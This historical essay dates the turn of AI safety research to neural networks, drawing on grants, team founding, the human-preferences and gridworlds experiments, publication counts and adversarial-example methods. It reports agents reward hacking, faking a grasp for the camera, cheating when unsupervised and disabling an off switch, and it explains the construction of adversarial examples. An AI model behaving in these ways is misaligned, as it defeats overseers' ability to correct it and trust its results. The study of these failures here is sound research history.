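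Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight projects would not have been funded without its money, and that six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It had also given Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, a place on the review panel. Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and at least four of those won grants. A year later he was the first author of *Concrete Problems*, so the panel included someone with a strong interest in the safety of machine learning.

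The small budgets surprised the reviewers. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. Most of the 37 grants could therefore pay for only a small part of a researcher's work, so counting each grant equally exaggerates how much new research the program funded, on neural networks or any other topic.

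Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that researchers might describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant. The publication list for the Future of Life Institute's grant program includes a technical report from 2013, two years before the grants, although the institute may have listed it as background. The same concern applies to Li's project. The institute's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017) presents his team's research as basic work on deep learning, which Li might have done without calling it safety research. Excluding his project would not change the onset date of 1 July 2015, because the institute announced Sotala's and Herd's projects on the same day.

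## When safety teams formed and whom they hired

Hiring records cover companies, which could not apply for the 2015 grants. Hiring a full-time safety researcher at a laboratory that trains neural networks is also a bigger commitment than many of those grants, which paid less per year than a graduate student costs. By the end of 2016, researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had begun safety work related to machine learning. Teams are harder to date than papers, because a company can start a team without announcing it.

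### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, two years before AlexNet. Legg already had a link to the AI risk community. He had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*.

The first public sign of safety activity at DeepMind was an ethics board. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported that Google was setting up the board on 26 January 2014, the day its purchase of DeepMind became public. The board was reportedly a condition of the deal, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. If the board counted as a response to DQN, the lag would be about five weeks.

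But an ethics board oversees a company's decisions and does not run experiments or publish papers, so it should not count as a research team. It is also unclear how much this board oversaw. The Guardian asked several times, but DeepMind would not say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. If the reports about the deal are right, the board is evidence that DeepMind's founders cared enough about the risks to bargain over them.

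DeepMind's safety group became public in late 2016. Business Insider reported that the group had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. MIRI's December newsletter (2016) also reported that Krakovna and Leike had joined. The group therefore existed within 36 months of the DQN preprint, and possibly earlier.

Safety research at DeepMind had begun before these reports. Earlier in 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a mathematical paper on how people could interrupt a reinforcement learner without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In December 2017, DeepMind (2017) called its technical safety team "established" and listed it separately from DeepMind Ethics & Society, which it had launched that October to study the social effects of AI.

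### Google Brain, OpenAI and Berkeley

Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain in 2011. Its first major safety paper was *Concrete Problems*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Brain wrote with three outside researchers. The three at Brain may not have formed a team, and there is no clear founding date for a safety team there. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the end of 2016.

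OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its best-known backers. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, led its research. Six months later, OpenAI's John Schulman co-authored *Concrete Problems*. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) praised OpenAI's demonstration of reward hacking in Universe, its new collection of games for training AI. In a boat race, the agent scored more by circling to collect points than it could have by finishing the course. In June 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) mentioned a "safety team" and invited readers to apply to join it.

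CHAI has the clearest starting date because it was a new academic centre, which Stuart Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016. His paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" appeared at a conference that December, so they had probably written it before the centre opened. The paper describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

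| Group | Organisation began | First safety paper | Safety team existed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | *Safely Interruptible Agents*, 2016 | December 2016 |
| Google Brain | 2011 | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | No clear date |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | June 2017 |
| CHAI | August 2016 | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | August 2016 |

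The first papers all date from 2016, about two and a half to three years after the DQN preprint. The dates in the last column are upper limits, since OpenAI very likely had a safety team before it mentioned one in a post. Two of the three papers in the table were mainly theoretical, so founding a safety team did not necessarily mean starting experiments on neural networks.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

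DeepMind and OpenAI jointly published the best-known early experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, on 12 June 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them access to the score. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which the agent was doing better. These choices trained a reward model, which then rated the agent, as in DeepMind's 2018 plan.

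The reward model scored a clip by adding up the rewards it predicted for each moment. It then used the scores of two clips to calculate the probability $P$ that the person preferred the first, with the same formula that Ziegler and colleagues later used for four pieces of text.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of choices were random, which changes the chance to

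$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

If the first clip's total is 2 points higher, $P$ is 88% and $P'$ is 84%. $P'$ never exceeds 95%, however large the difference, which limits how much one worker's mistake can distort the training.

With 700 human choices per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 choices per game, they learned a good deal in most of the seven Atari games but often did worse than agents trained on the score. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than training on the score because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

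In the most useful result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that had no score, from about 900 choices between pairs of video clips. A person made these choices in less than an hour. According to OpenAI, its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and the result was less elegant. The person watched about 45 minutes of the robot's roughly 70 hours of simulated experience, or about 1%, in clips of 1.5 seconds each.

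The experiment also produced failures that safety researchers had predicted. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, called this reward hacking. In another test, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth.

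This experiment gives a more precise measure of the delay, because its seven Atari games were the same ones DQN's inventors had used 42 months earlier. Riad Akrour and colleagues had already used learning from comparisons by 2012, on much simpler tasks. Money was not an obstacle either, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

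Christiano and colleagues used training methods from 2015 and 2016, partly because the predicted reward kept changing as the network learned, which makes training harder. A team that tried the experiment with DQN in early 2014 might therefore have failed. If 2015 is the fair starting point, the delay is about two years. Still, even a failed attempt in 2014 might have been informative, and there is no sign that anyone in the AI risk community made one.

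### Nine small tests

DeepMind's team published *AI Safety Gridworlds* five months later. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) introduced it in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* as part of a recent shift from theory to experiments. The paper presents nine small worlds, each a grid of squares. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures whether it did what its designers wanted.

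One of these worlds tests MIRI's off-switch problem experimentally. The shortest route to the goal crosses an off switch, a square that stops the agent half the time. A longer route passes a button that disables the switch. A2C, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, learned to press the button. Another agent, Rainbow, took the shortest route without pressing it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory had predicted for agents of its type. Whether an agent disabled the switch therefore depended on how it was trained. Nobody could have predicted this from an analysis of ideal agents that left out the training method.

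Two other worlds tested whether agents would cheat. In one, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present, and both agents took it when the supervisor was away. In the other, each agent was supposed to water tomatoes but instead put a bucket over its head, which made every plant look watered. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau called such failures unsurprising because nobody had designed the agents to solve these problems.

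The networks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* had only two hidden layers of 100 units each. The agents cheated because cheating earned more reward, so DQN would probably have done the same in 2014. A lack of tools therefore doesn't easily explain the 47 months between the DQN preprint and the paper. But small worlds leave out most of what makes real tasks difficult. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepMind article AI Safety Gridworlds* found the paper helpful but far from complete, and doubted that it was a strong sign that DeepMind would give more attention to AI risk. The tests were still in use in 2026, when *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* applied text versions of them to language models, with prompts that described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal.

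The *Timeline of AI safety* wrongly dates *AI Safety Gridworlds* to 5 March 2017. The preprint's serial number is from November 2017, and DeepMind described the paper as new in a post on 28 November. The timeline's entry quotes phrases from that post. The paper also tests Rainbow, which first appeared in October. Using the March date would make the lag from DQN eight months too short and place the paper before the experiment on human preferences.

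### Entry or conversion

The early careers of these researchers help show whether safety work on neural networks grew through entry or conversion. The table covers 16 people: the three DeepMind hires that Business Insider named, and everyone who wrote one of the first papers, or the 2017 paper on human preferences, while in one of the four groups. A person has a tie to the AI risk community if, before joining, they had founded, worked for or advised one of its organisations or funders, or received a grant or prize from one.

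| Background before joining | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the AI risk community | Christiano | 1 |
| Both | Amodei, Krakovna, Legg, Leike, Russell | 5 |
| Machine learning or other AI research, with no known tie | Abbeel, Brown, Dragan, Hadfield-Menell, Mané, Martic, Olah, Orseau, Ortega, Schulman | 10 |

Ten of the 16 had no known tie, and some of the other six are borderline. Legg's only tie is a prize. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel for the 2015 grants, but he worked in machine learning. Counting only people who had founded or worked for an AI risk organisation would move both to the last row and leave four people with ties.

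Most of these researchers were therefore new to AI safety. Leike is the clearest example of someone who moved from theoretical safety research to deep learning. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists him as a research associate who had solved a problem in game theory with two MIRI researchers. In November 2016 he published a theoretical measure of how thoroughly a reinforcement learner has explored. Seven months later he was second author of the paper on human preferences. Christiano, its first author, had launched AI Impacts with Katja Grace in 2014 and led one of the more theoretical projects among the 2015 grants.

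Krakovna and Orseau are less clear cases. Krakovna studied statistics and machine learning, and became convinced of the importance of AI safety through the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she said that organising the institute's events introduced her to AI researchers and drew her thesis towards machine learning. She did not mention AlexNet or any other milestone. Orseau had been writing about self-modifying agents since 2011, so he had worked on safety questions, but he had no known tie to the AI risk community.

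Two of the 16 clearly converted, or four on a generous count, but they had an outsized influence. Christiano and Leike led the experiment on human preferences, and Leike, Krakovna and Orseau introduced the gridworlds to the public. People who had thought about the safety of ideal agents knew which failures to look for, and their colleagues from machine learning knew how to train the networks.

At least four of the eight people who worked on DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Legg, Leike, Orseau and Tom Everitt) had worked with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of an ideal learning agent. Legg may have helped bring them together, since NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that he spent much of his time on hiring. DeepMind had about 400 employees around then, so even if all eight had worked only on safety, they would have made up about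 2% of the company.

### Job postings and staff records

Sixteen people is a small sample, and a historian who wants a larger one has to use staff records. Archived careers pages are one source. If a laboratory's page advertises a safety job in a copy saved in March but not in one saved in January, the laboratory posted the job between those dates. A posting shows whom the laboratory wanted to hire, but not whether it hired anyone. Careers pages can also miss people whom a laboratory recruits privately.

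Career guides show when outsiders could learn that such jobs existed. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, published a profile of AI risk in April 2016, an article on working in AI safety a year later, and a guide to AI policy careers in June 2017. The profile came early enough to have influenced some of the first hires, although Krakovna had already co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The two 2017 publications came too late to influence the first hires but may have influenced later ones.

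AI Watch, a database of the field's people and organisations, was started on 23 October 2017, after all four groups had formed, so its staff counts for earlier years rely on reconstructed entries. These can easily miss people who had left the field by then. Suppose that in 2014 the field had 20 researchers, 4 of whom studied neural networks. If 8 of the other 16 left before 2017 and never entered the database, the share for 2014 would appear to be 4 out of 12, or 33%, instead of 20%. The same website hosts AI Watch and the *Timeline of AI safety*, so agreement between them only weakly confirms a date.

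News reports have gaps too. MIRI's newsletter mentioned Krakovna and Leike, who came from organisations its readers knew, but not Ortega, who joined DeepMind at the same time and had a doctorate in machine learning. A reader relying on the newsletter would conclude that all of DeepMind's new safety researchers came from the AI risk community. Business Insider named all three, but relied largely on a tweet, a LinkedIn profile and personal websites because DeepMind did not immediately respond to its questions.

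People who did safety work under another title or employer can be hard to find even in accurate records. Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist, so a search for "safety researcher" would miss him. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave about $400,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate charity, partly to supply CHAI with contract workers who might not appear on the centre's staff list. David Krueger was a doctoral student at Mila, the Montreal deep learning institute, but had also worked with the safety teams at FHI and DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy*.

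Sources can list different affiliations for the same researcher on the same work. DeepMind's post on the human preferences experiment places Tom Brown at OpenAI, while the conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* lists him at Google Brain. He had probably changed jobs before the conference. A count of safety researchers based on the conference paper would assign him to Google Brain, though he did the work at OpenAI.

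## What counts of forum posts and papers show

Grant and staff lists cover only a few dozen projects and people, but several teams have counted thousands of publications. They agree that safety research has grown fast since the mid-2010s. But most of their counts start too late to show when the research turned to neural networks, and those that start earlier sort papers by topic, not by the kind of AI system studied.

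### Five groups of posts and preprints

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled the collection closest to the AI risk community, combining 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum with 707 preprints in *Understanding AI alignment research*. To group these items by wording, they used a program called SPECTER, which turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Many forum posts have no abstract, so they used the first few paragraphs instead. A standard method called k-means then divided the items into five groups, placing each item in the group whose average it most resembled.

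K-means requires its users to choose the number of groups, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their choice was partly subjective. They named the groups afterwards, based on the most prolific authors in each, and checked the names against the most common words.

| Group | Subject | Articles | Share by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 29% |
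| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 | 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 13% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics | 383 | 18% |
| Value alignment | Human preferences and how to learn them | 670 | 25% |

The percentages are upper limits because some of these authors wrote articles together. The group sizes are approximate, since they add up to 3,201 but the sample had only 2,845 items.

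"Alignment foundations", which Kirchner and colleagues identified as the historical origin of the field, roughly corresponds to agent foundations. Theory appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work on reinforcement learners and language models mostly as preprints. This fits the order in which the agendas were published, but it does not show when half the field's work concerned neural networks, because the grouping does not separate work on trained networks from work on idealised agents. An article on value alignment, for example, may be about either.

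Counting articles also gives a few prolific writers a lot of weight. Stuart Armstrong alone wrote 154 of the 988 articles on alignment foundations. A count of researchers would probably put a smaller share of the field in alignment foundations.

The yearly total rose from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, doubling about every 14 months. Some of this growth came from the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018. Because the total grew so fast, most of the sample dates from its last few years, and the articles from 2012 to 2016 therefore had little influence on the groups.

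The count of preprints falsely showed a decline after 2019 because Kirchner and colleagues had started from a bibliography made in 2020 and added later papers by hand. To find the missing ones, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment preprints from other preprints they cited. Given one of each, it would score the alignment preprint higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used it to add 4,621 preprints, over six times as many as they had chosen by hand. This removed the decline, but the new count probably includes many papers that a careful reader would leave out.

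### Why the starting year differs

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic dated the rise in research to 2015. They searched three databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019, with separate queries for topics such as AI ethics, fairness and safe exploration. The explainability query required the word "explainable" and a term such as "machine learning". The query for resistance to deliberate attacks required the phrase "adversarial examples", meaning inputs designed to fool a learning system.

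The researchers adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. That kept out most unrelated papers but did not show how many relevant ones the queries missed. Many of the papers they found had little to do with either deep learning or the AI risk community. "Deep learning" was a keyword on 1,910 papers, but "decision trees" was on 1,017 and "fuzzy systems" on 929. Explainability contributed more to the growth than any other topic.

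In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) dated the growth to 2016. They searched two databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383, or 14%. To be kept, a paper had to give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation and be useful beyond one narrow application.

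The two teams therefore counted different things. A paper on explaining a medical diagnosis program could match the query that Juric and colleagues used, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably have excluded it. Their chart also begins in 2015, so the earliest rise it could show was from 2015 to 2016. Including *Concrete Problems* among their 11 starting works also favoured later papers, because nobody could cite it before 2016.

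A one-year difference would mean little even without these reasons, because steady exponential growth has no starting point. Suppose a field's output doubles every year and a chart ends in year $T$. The height of the curve in an earlier year $t$, as a fraction of its final height, is

$$\frac{N(t)}{N(T)} = 2^{-(T-t)}$$

If readers notice the curve once it reaches about 5% of its final height, the field will always seem to take off a little over four years before the chart ends. A chart ending in 2019 would show a take-off around 2015, and one ending in 2022 around 2018. Juric and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues reported roughly these years for charts with those end dates. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched until November 2023 and still saw growth from 2016, so the end date of their search can explain that year only if their papers multiplied more slowly.

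### A count that covers the right years

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses data going back to 2010. Toner and Acharya worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's map of science groups papers by their citations to one another. The two researchers used keywords to find 42 groups of AI papers in the map, then read titles and abstracts and kept eight groups, which contained 15,197 papers.

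| Area | Papers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unusual conditions) | 6,154 | Almost none before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, fast from about 2017 |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model works) | 5,004 | Fast in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning (learning what people want) | 4,039 | Already steady in the early 2010s, then faster |

The robustness papers are the clearest sign of a new subject, and most of them concern adversarial examples. But these groups include work on the topic done for any reason. Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward learning research had aims other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Their estimates of relevance are also rough. For one reward learning group, they gave 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

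They found a ninth group that is closer to the AI risk community. It has 1,268 papers on subjects such as superintelligence and the future of AI, and they judged about 41% of these, or roughly 520, relevant to AI safety. The group grew steadily from 2010, which suggests that AlexNet and AlphaGo did not cause a sudden jump in writing about AI risk.

The steady growth does not show whether the content of that writing changed, and grouping by citation could hide such a change. If a researcher who had written about superintelligence began to train Atari agents from human feedback, the new papers would mostly cite work on reinforcement learning and would probably fall into another group. A complete shift to neural networks could therefore look like a slowdown in research on AI risk.

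### How the definition changes the total

The broadest count, in *The state of global AI safety research* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), included subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO estimated that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research, and that yearly output grew by 315% over that period.

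If that growth was steady, about 2,200 of the articles came out in 2017. Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 before their sample began its rapid rise that year. The broad definition therefore gives a field about a hundred times larger than the narrow one, at a time when the turn to neural networks was well under way. Under the broad definition, a few dozen people at MIRI and FHI could not have affected the field's share.

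People who count papers at the same conferences also define safety differently. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They used a list of keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They wanted to know how separate the two fields were, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They counted robustness and the verification of learning systems as safety.

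Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. They defined safety research more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27% met this definition. Another 31% counted as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning.

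Even with a fixed definition, it is hard to judge whether safety is a main aim of a paper or only a passing justification. Silva and Oduro had two language models make this judgement. They agreed 85% of the time, but most papers passed the test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if the models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Silva and Oduro reported 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. The judgement of whether a paper counts was therefore the least reliable in the study.

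### Nine papers in 2019

Another count, from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
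| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share grew 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the starting figure is based on nine papers. The count includes every accepted paper, so it has no ordinary sampling error, but chance still affects how many safety papers researchers finish and reviewers accept in a given year. If such papers arrive independently at a constant average rate, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of nine gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 17.1 for the average. The underlying share in 2019 could then have been between 0.15% and 0.63%, and the growth between about 13-fold and 55-fold.

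Errors by the language model could matter just as much. If it wrongly classed one in 1,000 of the other papers as safety papers, it would have added about three to the 2019 total of nine. An error rate of one in 300 could have produced all nine. The same rate in 2026 would have added only about 37 papers to a total of 999.

Most of the growth came from people outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The number of papers without such a link rose from 4 to 804. The search probably undercounted links, because it used a fixed list of organisations and could miss some acknowledgements. Nine papers are also too few to establish the 2019 share, which could have been anywhere from 21% to 86%. Still, the increase from 4 to 804 is strong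 evidence that the field grew through new people entering it, at least after 2019.

### Agent foundations and the largest early topic

In Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at ten conferences, the share on agent foundations fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 share is based on only six of 34 papers, so its uncertainty range is wide, from about 8% to 34%. Silva and Oduro marked the 2020 shares as unstable.

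Agent foundations made up 0.6% of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025, or about eight papers. The number of papers on the subject had risen slightly, while its share had fallen by 17 percentage points. The share could fall without anyone abandoning the subject because other kinds of safety research grew, mostly work on language models. These conferences are also a poor place to look for agent foundations, since Kirchner and colleagues found that such work mostly appears on the Alignment Forum.

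The two conference counts differ on the largest safety topic of the early 2020s. In the count of three conferences, robustness against attacks was the largest until interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's count, research on interpreting and understanding models already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020.

Silva and Oduro's rules explain much of the difference. Silva and Oduro count research on attacks as safety only if it concerns language models or agents, and they class attacks on image classifiers as reliability instead. But they count interpretability research as safety even if it uses toy models, as long as it gives general insight into how models work. Before chatbots became common, much of the research on attacks used image classifiers, so these rules remove many early robustness papers and keep the interpretability papers. Consistent with this, Silva and Oduro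 found 127 papers on robustness against attacks at ten conferences, while the other count found 298 at three, although it also covered 2019 and 2026.

The disagreement hardly affects the dating of the turn to neural networks, since both topics mostly concern trained networks. If the 19 papers on understanding models that Silva and Oduro counted for 2020 were nearly all about networks, then probably more than half of the safety research at these conferences was about networks by that year. The count cannot show whether the share first passed half in 2020 or several years earlier. Machine learning conferences also attract people who train models, so the share there was probably higher than in the AI risk community.

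### The years that the counts miss

| Count | Sample | Years | Why it cannot date the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Database results on separate topics | 1985–2019 | Does not separate the AI risk community from other fields |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers | Growth charts from about 2010 | Groups papers by citation |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers | Chart from 2015 to 2023 | Leaves out forums |
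| Kirchner and colleagues | 2,845 posts and preprints | To March 2022 | The forum opened in 2018 |
| ETO | About 30,000 articles | 2017–2022 | Starts too late |
| Three conferences | 2,328 papers | 2019–2026 | Starts too late |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers, including ethics | 2020–2025 | Starts too late |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 papers | 2020–2025 | Starts too late |

We lack a count of what the AI risk community discussed between AlexNet in 2012 and the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018. LessWrong was active throughout those years, and MIRI posted regularly on its own website. Counting how many of their AI posts discussed neural networks each quarter would show the turn to deep learning directly.

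Nobody seems to have published a count of forum posts and papers that tracks the turn to deep learning, although much of the material is ready to use. Kirchner and colleagues collected about 28,250 LessWrong posts and 479 articles from MIRI's website, but used the LessWrong posts only as a baseline. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote that a comprehensive study would analyse the forums in detail.

### How to count the forum posts

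LessWrong covers many subjects besides AI, so a researcher would first need to find the posts on AI and then search those for mentions of neural networks. These terms would be a reasonable start.

| Purpose | Search terms | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on AI | "artificial intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "friendly AI", "machine learning" | Posts that use AI as a passing example |
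| Neural networks as a method | "neural net", "deep learning", "convolutional", "backprop" | Posts about the brain |
| Particular systems | "AlexNet", "ImageNet", "DQN", "AlphaGo" | Links to news with no discussion |
| Other methods, as a check | "genetic algorithm", "Bayesian network", "expert system" | Passing references |

The last row counts posts on genetic algorithms, which helps to interpret a rise in posts on neural networks. If both became more common at the same rate, LessWrong members were discussing technical methods more in general, and the rise may have had little to do with deep learning.

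Two people should then read the posts without seeing the author or date. They could sort each one by how far it engages with neural networks, from a passing mention to a proposal for research on them. Hiding the date would not work perfectly, because a post about AlphaGo's match cannot be from 2013. The readers should also check a sample of the AI posts that the search did not pick out. Suppose a quarter has 100 posts on AI and the search finds 30 of them. If 80% of those 30 really discuss neural networks, and so do 10% of the other 70, the corrected share is

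$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.31$$

Reading 100 posts from each of the 28 quarters from 2012 to 2018 would be manageable. At five minutes a post, the 2,800 posts would take each reader about 233 hours. With 100 posts a quarter, a share of 20% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. Yearly shares would suit MIRI's website better, because it has too few articles for quarterly figures. Even if all 479 articles dated from these seven years, there would be only about 17 a quarter, and the margin of error would be about 19 points.

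The researcher would also need a comparison group to measure a relative lag. Papers from AAAI, the broad AI conference, would be fairer than papers from a machine learning conference, where neural networks were always more likely to be popular. But people can write a forum post in an evening, while a conference paper takes months, so a shift to deep learning would show up sooner on the forum. Posts about AI on a general programmers' forum such as Hacker News would be a closer match.

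To distinguish new authors from existing ones who turned to deep learning, the researcher could track everyone who had posted about AI before the ImageNet results of October 2012 and separately calculate the share of their posts about deep learning. Counting each author once per quarter, as well as counting every post, would also help keep one prolific writer from skewing the result.

If the share of LessWrong posts about deep learning rose soon after the DQN preprint, that would suggest the AI risk community noticed deep learning early but was slow to change its research. If the share stayed flat until AlphaGo's match in 2016, critics would have a stronger case that the community wasn't paying attention.

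## Safety research on neural networks outside the AI risk community

By the end of 2013, machine learning researchers with no stated concern about catastrophe were studying how neural networks fail. Few of their papers would appear in a count of posts on LessWrong or MIRI's website, but several later became standard references in AI safety. If this work counts as safety research, the first response came about 15 months after AlexNet, compared with 33 months for the first known grants for safety projects on neural networks.

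### How an invisible change fools a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong answer. Their paper came out in December, the same month as the DQN preprint. One of its seven authors, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to build AlexNet. Their method had four steps:

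1. Take a photograph $x$, with every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose a wrong label $l$, such as "ostrich".
2. Calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
3. Look for a change $r$ to the pixels that minimises $c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$. The loss is low when the network is confident that the altered picture shows an ostrich, and $c$ sets how heavily a large change counts against the result.
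4. Try different values of $c$ to find a very small change that still produces the wrong label.

Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet misclassify every picture they tried by altering it slightly. Across 64 photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. People could not see any difference, but AlexNet now classified the pictures as ostriches. According to Toner and Acharya, the pictures included a school bus and a fluffy white dog. Szegedy and colleagues called such altered pictures "adversarial examples".

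The result was surprising because AlexNet was good at classifying photographs outside its training data. Researchers had assumed that a network able to recognise a dog in a new photograph would also recognise it in a nearly identical copy.

Random noise did far less damage than deliberate changes. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

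Changes made to fool one network could also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They altered test digits to fool the first network and showed them to the second, which got 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the alterations by roughly half, the second network got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for noise. These networks had only about 89,000 weights each, so a researcher could have repeated this experiment without a large laboratory.

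### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples were extremely rare but lay close to almost every normal picture. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation based on how a single unit adds up its inputs.

Suppose an attacker can change each input by a small amount $\epsilon$. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the total the same way. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total rises by

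$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value changes by $\epsilon$ = 0.007 in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03.

A deep network is more complicated than one unit, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its behaviour is close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" needs only one calculation:

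$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

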